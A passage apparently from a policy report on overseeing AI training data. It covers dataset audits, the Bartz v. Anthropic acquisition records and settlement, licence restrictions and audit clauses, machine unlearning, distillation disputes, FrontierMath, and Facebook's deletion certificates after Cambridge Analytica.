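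Such access allowed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to find illegal material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links and captions that developers had used to train image generators. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse images. He had selected entries that automated scores marked as likely unsafe and compared the images with hashes of known abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 cases. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the dataset, withdrew it, then released a cleaned version in 2024.

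The suspected entries were fewer than one in a million, so Thiel needed the whole list to find them. But the public list could also have led others to the illegal images, and developers had already trained models on the data by the time he found them. If a private image collection contained the same material, its owner and licensees might be the only people able to notice.

Open data also lets researchers check what restrictions websites had set. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three open collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 largest domains from each collection, 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 chosen at random. They then used monthly copies from the Wayback Machine, a web archive, to trace changes since 2016 in each site's terms of service and robots.txt,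 a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three collections came from sites whose robots.txt files fully blocked at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5 to 7% overall, and from under 3% to between 20 and 33% among the largest domains. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. A site's robots.txt file and terms of service often contradicted each other, so a developer that obeyed robots.txt could still have broken the terms.

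C4 consists of pages copied in April 2019, years before most of the restrictions appeared, so a site owner's objection in 2024 does not show that the owner opposed the original copying. Longpre and colleagues also do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent. But the crawl date is public, so researchers can look up the rules that applied at the time.

A web address shows where a text appeared, but not who wrote it or whether the site had any right to publish it. A licence is better evidence of the right to publish, since the licensor at least promises that it holds the rights. Scraped data can also be as closed to outsiders as any licensed archive. Anthropic, for example, has not published the pages that its own crawler collected between 2024 and 2026.

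Outsiders can inspect the training data of Apertus and of other recent models, such as Olmo 3, whose data the Allen Institute for AI has released. In 2025, the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its builders had to judge whether each stated licence was genuine, so an open collection depends on the same checks on who owns the rights as a commercial one.

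Tools for tracing data have also improved. The Data Provenance Initiative's website lets a developer select datasets by licence, source or language, and generates a summary of the selection, a form of data card. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, also from 2025, finds passages in the training data that match the wording of an answer from one of the institute's models. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues describe efforts to extend SPDX, a standard format for listing software components and their licences, to cover datasets and models. They point out that such tools assume that licence information exists and is reliable, and their own audit casts doubt on that.

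### Acquisition records after *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In the United States, a developer's liability can now depend more on how it obtained a copy of a work than on whether it trained on that copy. Anthropic both downloaded books and bought them. One of its founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021, and the company later downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). In 2024 it began buying print books in bulk, many of them second-hand, and paid contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

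Judge William Alsup ruled on each use separately. He held that training was fair use, that the pirated library was not, and that Anthropic could lawfully replace a purchased print copy with a scan. Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* was in the pirate libraries and among the scanned books, so Anthropic could distinguish its lawful and unlawful copies only by the record of where each file came from.

The case against Anthropic went forward on behalf of a class of copyright owners. According to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025), the class covered books that the company had downloaded from the two libraries "regardless of whether they were used for AI training". Under the class definition in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the owner must also have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication,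 and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. An author's eligibility for payment could therefore depend on a download log.

The pirate libraries' catalogues also helped determine which authors could claim as a group. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues of titles, authors and ISBNs (standard book numbers). The law firm Benesch notes that they also contained hashes, which helped the plaintiffs' lawyers identify the owners. Books3 had less information and more incomplete files, and Alsup left it out of the class because its titles and authors would be too difficult to identify. Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the three authors who brought the case, had written a book that the court found in Books3 but in no other pirated source.

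This gives developers mixed incentives. A detailed catalogue of unlawful copies makes it easier for owners to sue together, as the exclusion of Books3 shows. But poor records can hurt a developer too, because fair use is a defence and the developer must prove the facts behind it. Anthropic argued that it had needed the pirated books for training but resisted showing which ones it had used. Alsup wrote that "all deficiencies must be held against Anthropic". He also declined to rule in its favour on copies made for purposes other than training, partly because it had given too little information about them. A developer has good reason to keep full records if it acquires its data lawfully, but may prefer to keep few if it does not.

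The ruling supports data licensing less than it might seem to. In spring 2024 Anthropic contacted major publishers about licensing books for training, but let the conversations lapse and bought print copies instead. Alsup accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to income from it. On this reasoning, a receipt for a used paperback protects a developer as well as a licence does. An overseer can use the receipt as evidence of lawful purchase, but not to find out whether the author consented or which models were trained on the book.

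The decision came from a single district court, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties settled. A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and owners had claimed about 91% of them, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing separately, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

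The settled works equal about 7% of the seven million downloaded copies. Publishers Weekly, in *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*, explains that many files were duplicates or not books, and that many titles had never been registered. Lawyers in effect had to reconstruct an ingestion record years after the downloads. According to the settlement's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the parties had to combine the text of the files, the pirate libraries' catalogues and official copyright registrations to produce a reliable list. The *Order on Final Approval* (2026) confirms that a work missing from this list is outside the class.

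Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them. Lieff Cabraser, the authors' law firm, explains in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the company certified it had not used this material in any commercial model. The Associated Press, however, described the books as used to train Claude, and Alsup found that Anthropic had trained models on parts of both collections. The certification could still be accurate if the company never released those models. Once the files are gone, anyone wanting to check the certification will depend largely on Anthropic's records of its data mixtures, including the spreadsheet it took back.

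## Restrictions on how licensed data may be used

A data licence can specify what a developer may do with the material. Outsiders know these limits mainly from announcements, news reports and people who have seen the terms. One of the better-described examples is HarperCollins's 2024 licence of books to a large technology company. HarperCollins did not name the company, but Publishers Lunch's *Microsoft Is HarperCollins AI Licensee* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that it was Microsoft.

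According to Publishers Weekly, the HarperCollins licence covers selected older non-fiction titles for three years, and authors must opt in. They split a fee of $5,000 a title equally with the publisher. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* adds that the buyer agreed to limit how much of a book its system may reproduce and not to scrape text from pirate sites. Some breaches of restrictions like these are much easier to notice than others.

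### Purpose and named models

The most basic restriction concerns purpose. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025) advises licensors to define permitted uses narrowly, stating whether the licensee may train on the content, display extracts from it, combine it with other material or make derivative works.

Getty Images (2025) announced that Perplexity, an AI search company, could show Getty's pictures across its search and discovery tools, and that Perplexity would improve how it displays images, including a credit and a link to the source. The announcement does not mention training. A licensee normally receives only the rights that the contract grants, so if the contract matches the announcement, it would not cover training on the pictures, even without an express ban.

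Getty or any user could see if Perplexity left out the credits, but users probably couldn't tell if it saved the pictures and trained an image generator on them. Getty might suspect such training, because Perplexity gets the pictures through Getty's software interface, and Getty could notice far more requests than a search product needs. A licensor that hands over a whole archive at once would not see this pattern of requests.

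Ordinary picture licences are easier to police than licences for AI training data. The standard Getty Images contract can limit a customer to a particular use, medium, period, print run and territory. If a photographer finds a picture in a magazine that the licence doesn't cover, the published picture is itself evidence of the breach.

A licence may also restrict training to a particular model. Bloomberg's source said that Microsoft wanted the HarperCollins books for a model it had not yet announced, and did not plan to use them to generate new books. HarperCollins's statement refers to "training AI models", in the plural, so it is unclear whether the contract limits Microsoft to one. Such a limit would need to define "model", because developers fine-tune a model into several versions and train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and a licensor could reasonably regard each of these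 as a new use.

If a developer used the books to train a second model that the licence forbids, its own engineers would be the most likely to know. The best evidence would be a record of its data mixtures, like the spreadsheet that the plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* obtained for a short time through their lawsuit.

### Limits on output

The Authors Guild says the cap on reproduction is 200 consecutive words "and/or 5 percent of a book's text". The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* describes this as a limit on how much of a book users can get from the system, but eWeek took it to limit how much of each book would go into training. The first reading matches the guild's account and makes more commercial sense, because under the second, Microsoft would be paying $5,000 for a small fraction of a book.

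In an 80,000-word book, 5% is 4,000 words, or twenty separate passages of 200 words. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether the system must stay within both limits or only one.

| What users obtain from an 80,000-word book | If both limits apply | If meeting either limit is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate passages of 200 words | Allowed | Allowed |
| One continuous passage of 4,000 words | Breach | Allowed |
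| 400 separate passages of 200 words, which make up the whole book | Breach | Allowed |
| One continuous passage of 5,000 words | Breach | Breach |

The guild presumably understood both limits to apply, because otherwise users could obtain the entire book in pieces. The contract may well be clearer than the guild's summary.

Even if both limits apply, the parties have to decide how to count the 5%. If it applies to each user, twenty users could each obtain a different 5% of the book and together reconstruct the whole. If it applies to all users combined, a popular book could reach its limit within days, and only the developer, which holds the logs, could add up the total. The limit of 200 consecutive words is simpler to check but easier to avoid. A model that changed one word in every 150 could reproduce a whole chapter without exceeding the limit.

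An author can test this restriction from outside by prompting the model for passages and comparing them with the book. This makes it the easiest HarperCollins term to monitor, provided the author knows which model to test. The literary agent Robert Gottlieb told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy about the offer, partly because they did not know who the buyer was.

Microsoft also has an agreement with Informa, the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the agreement included "limits on verbatim text reproduction", but gave no figure for them. These limits still allow a model to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure in its own words, so they are little help to a biosecurity evaluator.

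The pledge about pirate sites could be more useful to an overseer, because it concerns material that HarperCollins did not supply. The Authors Guild describes a promise not to scrape text from piracy websites, while Publishers Weekly reports an agreement not to train on pirated content. A developer that downloaded Books3 from another programmer would arguably keep the first promise but break the second. HarperCollins could not easily detect a breach of either promise. The details of Anthropic's pirated downloads emerged through a lawsuit.

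### Resale and deletion

Restrictions on resale forbid a licensee from passing the data on. A licensee could breach them by selling the data or by transferring it to a subsidiary, contractor or research partner. The licensor might notice if its material turned up in somebody else's dataset, and could trace the leak more easily if it had given each licensee a slightly different copy. It would be less likely to notice a transfer that both companies kept secret.

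Reddit's restrictions show that a ban on sharing data can also hinder an overseer. In May 2024 the company published a policy on its public content that bars licensees from making posts available to law enforcement agencies, using them in ways that violate intellectual property rights, or using posts that have since been deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, attributed the guidelines partly to how people perceived its data licensing, according to Bloomberg News' *Reddit Lays Out Content Policy While Seeking More Licensing Deals* (2024). The ban on passing posts to the police protects users. A contract cannot override a valid court order, but a licensee bound by this term would have a reason to refuse an informal request from an authority.

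The deletion duty covers posts that users remove and posts that Reddit removes for breaking its rules. *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes Reddit's requirement that partners respect users' decisions to delete their content. The post's author welcomes the protection but doubts it can work for training data, because developers will not retrain their models every time somebody deletes a comment.

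Many posts could be involved. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users of three popular Reddit forums for personal advice deleted roughly half of their submissions, most within the first day or week. These forums are probably not typical of Reddit, but they contain the kind of post that people have most reason to want deleted.

If a developer waited a few weeks before adding new posts to its training data, most of these deletions would happen first, and the developer would not have to remove those posts from a model. For later deletions, Reddit would need to send each licensee a continuing list of deleted posts, and the licensee would have to find every copy.

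Reddit could not tell from outside whether a licensee had ignored the list. The user who wrote a deleted post might notice only if a chatbot repeated something unmistakable from it, and even then the text could have come from a scraped copy that the contract does not cover. When a model fetches posts by retrieval, however, the licensee can remove a deleted post from the collection the model searches, and anyone can check whether the post still appears in answers.

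### What happens when a licence expires

The HarperCollins licence became public in November 2024, so its three-year term will probably end in late 2027. Informa's agreement with Microsoft also runs until 2027. Gottlieb was sceptical about the three-year term because nobody can untrain a model, so it was unclear what would happen when the term ended.

When a licence expires, the contract could require the developer to stop using the files in new training runs, delete them, or withdraw every model trained on them. Breaches of the first two requirements would be hard to detect, because the developer might only have kept an old backup or included a few million words in the next model's training data. Withdrawal of a model would be easy to verify, but a developer would be unlikely to agree to give up an expensive product because one of its many licences had expired.

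Training on a book slightly adjusts a very large number of a model's parameters, and other texts adjust the same parameters. The developer can delete the book's file but can't simply delete the book from the model, because no separate part of the model contains it. IAB tells licensors that, when data is licensed for a single use in training, nobody can truly remove what the model learned without destroying the model. It warns them not to copy terms from traditional licences, such as music licences, if those terms may be technically impossible for AI.

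Researchers have tried to solve this problem with machine unlearning, a group of methods for making a trained model forget specific data. The most reliable method is to train a new model without the data, which can cost about as much as training the original. A cheaper method divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. The developer can then remove a document by retraining only the model that used it. This guarantees that the document no longer influences the system, but the developer has to plan for it before training, and the combined system often performs worse than a single model trained on everything. The method is poorly suited to large language models, which benefit from learning from all their data together.

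Most methods for language models therefore adjust the finished model. One approach trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text while preserving its performance on other material. Afterwards the model may no longer recite the book or answer questions about it. But researchers have recovered material that such models seemed to have forgotten, which shows it was mostly hidden rather than removed. They did this by training the models briefly on related text, and sometimes just by storing the parameters with less numerical precision, which developers routinely do to save memory. A developer could honestly certify that it had applied one of these methods, but not that the model retained nothing from the book.

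It is also hard to define what the model should forget. A history book contains facts that appear in hundreds of other sources, and the developer may keep using those sources. The ideal result would be the model that training without the book would have produced, but that model doesn't exist for comparison unless the developer pays to train it.

A ban on new training is the more practical restriction, because developers replace their models often. If Microsoft removed the books from its training data in 2027, the models that had learned from them would gradually go out of use. This assumes that what they learned does not pass to their successors. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that a lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training, fine-tuning and later feedback. If an old model writes synthetic data for a new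 one, some of what it learned from the licensed data could carry over after the licence expires. To prevent this, the contract has to cover the old model's outputs as well as the licensor's files.

### Bans on training with a model's outputs

AI companies impose similar restrictions on their own customers. Their terms of use commonly forbid anyone to train a competing model on text their models produce. A dispute between the United States and China over distillation (training one model on another's outputs) has shown that these terms do little to stop a determined competitor.

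In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the developers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and to the unauthorised access.

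China's commerce ministry had already made a counter-accusation in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

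AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in November, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. It draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. A data licensor could also look for breaches by reading what a licensee's researchers publish, although a company hiding a breach would presumably publish less.

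The agencies recommend three immediate actions to American developers: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, and sharing information with one another. These are all technical or organisational measures, and none involves suing for breach of contract.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain why an AI company's lawsuit over a breach of its terms might fail. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. The companies probably have no copyright in their models' outputs, and several disclaim ownership or assign any rights to the user, so they would have to rely on contract law.

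US copyright law can override, or "preempt", a contract that tries to recreate rights copyright itself does not give. Courts disagree about how far this preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright and can usually be enforced. In 2022, another held that copyright law preempted a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the lyrics but had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation as the Genius case.

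They also argue that judges may refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a ban on competition. They add that developers who defend their own training on other people's work as fair use would be trying to deny their competitors the same argument.

Even a valid contract term binds only the customer who accepted it. If a customer posts a model's answers online and another company trains on them, that company has broken no contract. Martindale reports that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent.

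Henderson and Lemley regard bans on competition as harmful, but they would like some limits on dangerous uses of AI to be enforceable, and they think courts may be more willing to uphold those. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) likewise discusses voiding problematic terms by law and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones.

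Negotiated data licences are more likely to be enforceable than these terms of use. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X tried to use its terms to stop Bright Data from scraping and selling public posts. Judge Alsup held that copyright law preempted the claims, partly because X did not own its users' posts. But he distinguished X's standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of users, from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. HarperCollins and Microsoft signed a negotiated contract, and HarperCollins obtained permission from its authors, who own the rights. Reddit also negotiates with its licensees but, like X, does not own its users' posts. If a licensee passed those posts to another developer, Reddit could probably sue the licensee but would struggle to stop the recipient.

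*Bartz* also makes the contract more important. If training on a lawfully obtained book is fair use, an author may have no copyright claim against a licensee that trains a second model in breach of the licence. The author or publisher would have to sue for breach of contract and prove their losses. A court might award only the price of another licence. For 1,000 books at $5,000 each, that would be $5 million, which might not deter a large developer that is unlikely to be caught. A contract can provide for stronger remedies, but a licensor would need considerable bargaining power to obtain them.

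### FrontierMath and an unwritten promise

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until the day of the announcement.

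Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Under the arrangement, Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

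The restriction on OpenAI was much less formal. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. He was replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Besiroglu apologised for the lack of openness and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the funding. He also argued that AI companies benefit from tests their models have not seen.

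When Fortune's article appeared, OpenAI had not answered the magazine's question about its use of the FrontierMath problems. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not trained on FrontierMath data or used it to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said the organisation could not vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

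Several people who replied to the post urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because it was unclear how anyone would check compliance and because developers often train on test material without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever changes raised the score. This would make the final score less meaningful, but a promise not to "train" on the problems would not obviously forbid it.

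A spoken promise can be legally binding, but to enforce one, Epoch AI would have had to prove what the two sides had agreed and that OpenAI, which was paying for Epoch AI's work, had broken the agreement. Epoch AI also could not rely on ownership, because OpenAI owned the problems. Withholding some of the solutions was a better safeguard, since it did not depend on OpenAI's good faith or on anyone's memory of a conversation. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it had learned the answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference, because a model able to solve 25% of such problems would typically score about six percentage points above or below that by chance.

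## Audit rights inside the contract

Epoch AI could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise about FrontierMath, and most licensors cannot check whether developers follow the restrictions in their contracts. An audit right could help, but how much an audit reveals depends on how the clause is worded and whether the developer has kept useful records.

### The parts of an audit clause

The illustrative terms below resemble those that publishers, record companies and software firms use when they check royalty payments.

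| Part | What it settles | Illustrative term |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What allows the licensor to start an audit | No reason needed |
| Notice | How much warning the developer gets | 30 days, during which it must preserve relevant records |
| Frequency | How often the licensor may audit | Once a year, and again after a serious breach |
| Auditor | Who does the work | An independent firm that both sides accept |
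| Records in scope | What the auditor may see | Ingestion records, data mixtures and retrieval logs |
| Confidentiality | Who learns the results | The licensor learns of breaches but not of the developer's methods |
| Cost | Who pays | The licensor, unless the auditor finds a serious breach |
| Remedy | What follows a breach | Correction, extra payment, deletion or termination |

A developer may want to allow audits only when the licensor has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. This could make the right almost useless for training data, because the evidence of a breach is often in the developer's files, so the licensor would need an audit to find grounds for requesting one.

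What an audit can detect also depends on which records the auditor can search. A developer will tend to offer the files it has labelled with the licensor's name. These can show whether it kept using an article after the licence expired, but not whether it also scraped the article from another site. To find scraped copies, the auditor has to search the whole training set, including material that the developer has promised other licensors to keep private. The developer's staff could run the search under supervision and show the auditor only the matches. The auditor would then need to confirm that they had searched the real training set, which an accountant who normally checks royalty statements may not be able to do.

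Engineers who can do this work are expensive. A $100,000 audit would be 0.2% of the $50 million a year that Meta may pay News Corp, but 40 times the $2,500 that a HarperCollins author receives for a book. Royalty contracts often make the licensee pay for the audit if it has underpaid by more than a set percentage, such as 5%. A licensee on a fixed fee has no royalties to underpay, so the parties would need a different threshold, such as the number of articles used outside the licence.

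Developers regard their data mixtures as trade secrets, so they will probably insist that the auditor tell the licensor only whether they complied with the licence. An overseer that wanted to know more would need its own audit right, which the contract could grant to public authorities.

### What contracts and templates contain

Private contracts may well include audit clauses that cover training data, but almost all the public evidence for them comes from templates. In December 2025, the IAB noted that the full texts of the best-known content deals were still unpublished.

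One AI data licence is public because a party to it filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In May 2024 Tempus AI, an American company with a large database of de-identified patient records, licensed some of them to Pegasos, a Japanese company set up under a joint venture with SoftBank. Tempus AI's *Data License Agreement* (2024) lists building foundation models (large general-purpose models) among Pegasos's aims. The unredacted parts of the agreement give Tempus no right to audit how Pegasos uses the records. Pegasos promises to control which of its staff have access, to report security breaches and, when the licence ends, to return or destroy the data and certify any destruction in writing.

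Tempus redacted one whole clause of the fees section and part of the section's title, and the redacted text may give it a right to check payments. Tempus had other ways to learn what Pegasos was doing, because the contract treats Tempus as a shareholder and provides for some of its employees to work at Pegasos during the set-up period. A newspaper that licenses its archive to OpenAI has no such access.

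The contract's terms and prices are confidential, and any dispute goes to confidential arbitration. A side legally compelled to disclose something must normally warn the other, which can then ask a court to limit the disclosure. Tempus may end the licence if Pegasos uses the data for a forbidden purpose, but only after giving Pegasos time to correct the breach.

A licensor that suspects a breach may also disagree with the licensee about what the contract means. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a dispute between Fastcase, a legal research company, and Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Alexi denied any breach and argued that the licence was never meant to stop it from using Fastcase's data as source material for a generative AI product. Fastcase terminated the licence and sued. In December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the position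 that existed before the lawsuit. An audit could have established what Alexi did with the data, but the two companies would still have disagreed about whether the licence allowed it.

Published advice on drafting these contracts contains little about audits. The section on content licences in IAB's playbook covers nine issues, including exclusivity, attribution and what happens when a licence expires, but not audits. It mentions audit rights once, in brackets, as a way to check the calculations when a publisher takes a share of revenue, and does not suggest them for fixed-fee licences. Yet the playbook advises businesses that buy AI tools to ask vendors for proof of lawful sourcing, such as "license terms or audit records".

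Terms.Law's *AI Training Data Licensing*, a lawyer's memo on drafting such agreements, has no audit clause either. It recommends a provenance file in which the licensor sets out where the data came from, when and how it was collected, what consents apply and how it was processed. This would help an overseer check whether the licensor had obtained the data lawfully. But the information goes from licensor to developer, so the file doesn't show what the developer did with the data. Under the memo's approach, the full record also stays confidential, and the developer sees it only if someone brings a claim.

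AI Pay Per Crawl's *AI Licensing Contract Template* has a section on audit rights. This shows what one drafter thinks a publisher should request, but not that any AI developer has agreed to it. There is better evidence that developers agree to usage reports, a weaker obligation. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, existing AI licences routinely require these reports and set rules for keeping and deleting data. But the developer writes the reports itself, and a licensor without an audit right has to trust them.

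### How payment affects what gets measured

If a developer pays a single sum for an archive, neither side needs to know how often the developer uses each article. The licensor's income is the same however often that is, and the developer would be spending money on figures that could only cause it trouble. Jia and colleagues add that creators who have been bought out have no financial stake in policing misuse or maintaining records of consent. They describe the Associated Press's two-year deal as a flat fee, and found no public sign that payments under this or similar news deals rise with usage or retraining. Pegasos also agreed to pay a one-off fee of ¥7.5 billion, roughly $48 million at the time, for its first batch of records.

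A licensor paid in this way still has some reason to watch the developer, because it may want to charge again for the next model and can't if the developer quietly reuses the files. But it receives no regular statement to check, so it may not notice that anything is wrong.

A fee for each use requires a way to count uses, regular statements and a right to check them. IAB thinks periodic fees, or fees each time a bot copies a page, make the most sense for retrieval. Some publishers already have income that varies. The chief operating officer of *TIME*, quoted by Media and the Machine, said that some of its AI licensing revenue was fixed but "a lot of it is variable". In 2024, ProRata, an AI search company, split revenue 50/50 with its content partners based on usage, according to *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

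Retrieval is fairly easy to meter because each use is a separate event. The software can log each article it fetches, with the time, the publisher and an identifier. At the end of the month, it counts the entries and multiplies by the price. If it fetched a publisher's articles two million times at half a cent each, the publisher would receive $10,000.

The publisher can test this figure without seeing the whole log. It could ask the AI product questions until it had 500 answers that cited its articles, note the times, and have an auditor look for those 500 fetches in the log. If 50 were missing, the statement would probably be around 10% too low, provided the developer could not recognise the test questions and treat them differently. A publisher that supplies articles through its own software interface also has its own log, but this may undercount uses because a developer can fetch an article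 once, store it and use it in many answers.

No one can count how often a model uses a particular training article to answer questions, because all the training data adjusted the same parameters. To measure one article's effect directly, the developer would have to train the model again without it and compare the two versions. Doing this for each of ten million articles would require ten million more training runs. Even then, two runs on identical data usually differ slightly by chance, and this difference could easily be larger than the effect of a single article.

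The effects of individual articles also can't simply be added together. If two newspapers report the same election result, removing either report may change nothing, while removing both may leave the model unable to give the result. Jia and colleagues point out that the effect of the data also depends on the developer's filters, training settings and model design. Some methods need less computation because they estimate influence without retraining, and some collective licences require attribution tools. But an auditor would have trouble checking the estimates for a large commercial model.

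A licence can avoid the problem by charging for use in training instead of influence on the result. A publisher could charge ten cents for each article in each model trained on it, and calculate the fee from the developer's ingestion and mixture records. For a million articles the fee would be $100,000 a model, so hiding one model would deprive the publisher of as much as the audit in the earlier example cost. At one cent an article the publisher would lose only $10,000, and an audit would not be worth the money unless it suspected that the developer had hidden many models.

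### What a random sample can show

An auditor cannot check ten million articles by hand but can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a licence covers a publisher's own articles up to the end of 2023 and excludes reports from news agencies. The auditor draws 300 entries at random from the developer's record of that publisher's material and compares each with the schedule of works.

If 1% of the entries are out of scope, each draw has a 99% chance of being in scope. The chance that all 300 are in scope is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore finds at least one out-of-scope article with probability 1 − 0.99^300, about 95%. The total number of articles makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, but the share that is out of scope makes a great deal:

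| Share of entries out of scope | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Chance of finding at least one in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

If an auditor samples 300 entries and finds no out-of-scope articles, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of all entries are out of scope. Ten million entries could still include almost 100,000 such articles. Sampling can therefore catch large-scale carelessness, such as software that ignores the exclusion of agency reports, but would probably miss a few hundred valuable articles that someone added deliberately.

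The calculation also assumes that the record is complete, that the auditor chooses the sample and that the developer gives honest access. If the developer had left nine out of ten of the out-of-scope articles off the record, their share of the entries would fall from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would drop from 95% to 26%. If it had left them all off, no sample would contain any. The auditor must also be able to recognise a breach. An auditor who identified only half of the out-of-scope articles would have a 78% chance of finding at least one.

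The auditor needs to test whether the developer's record of its training data is complete before sampling from it. One method is to compare totals. If the ingestion and mixture records account for 14 trillion tokens, after allowing for repetition, but the training run logged 15 trillion, a trillion tokens are unexplained. The developer could also give the auditor a hash of the records when training begins. The auditor could then detect any changes made before the audit, but not records that were false from the start.

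### Facebook's certificates of deletion

A written certificate is much cheaper than an audit. Facebook relied on certificates after learning that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The data came from an app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the consultancy, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the app collected profiles from about 250,000 to 270,000 people who used it and from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had not used it.

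Kogan's company used the profiles to train an algorithm that predicted people's personalities. It then licensed the data and the resulting scores to SCL Elections, a British company that partly owned Cambridge Analytica. In 2015 it also handed over the Facebook data that had trained the algorithm.

Journalists reported on the project in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had done so. The FTC alleged in 2019 that other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it. The certificates could have been accurate about the signatories' own copies and still have left Facebook with a false impression, because the signatories could not certify what others had kept.

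Britain's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time. In a statement reproduced in *ICO issues maximum £500,000 fine to Facebook* (2018), the ICO said that the company had failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers, had done too little after December 2015 to make sure that those still holding the data deleted it, and had not suspended SCL Group from its platform until 2018. The law firm Bird & Bird says in *Facebook Cambridge Analytica monetary penalty* that the ICO's comments are relevant to any organisation that makes personal data available to others. That would include a platform that licenses its users' posts to AI developers.

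The FTC went further than Facebook had. Its final order required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any algorithms derived even partly from it within ten days, and to provide a written statement. The consultancy had already filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, so the order could do little to change its behaviour.

### Audits of NHS patient data

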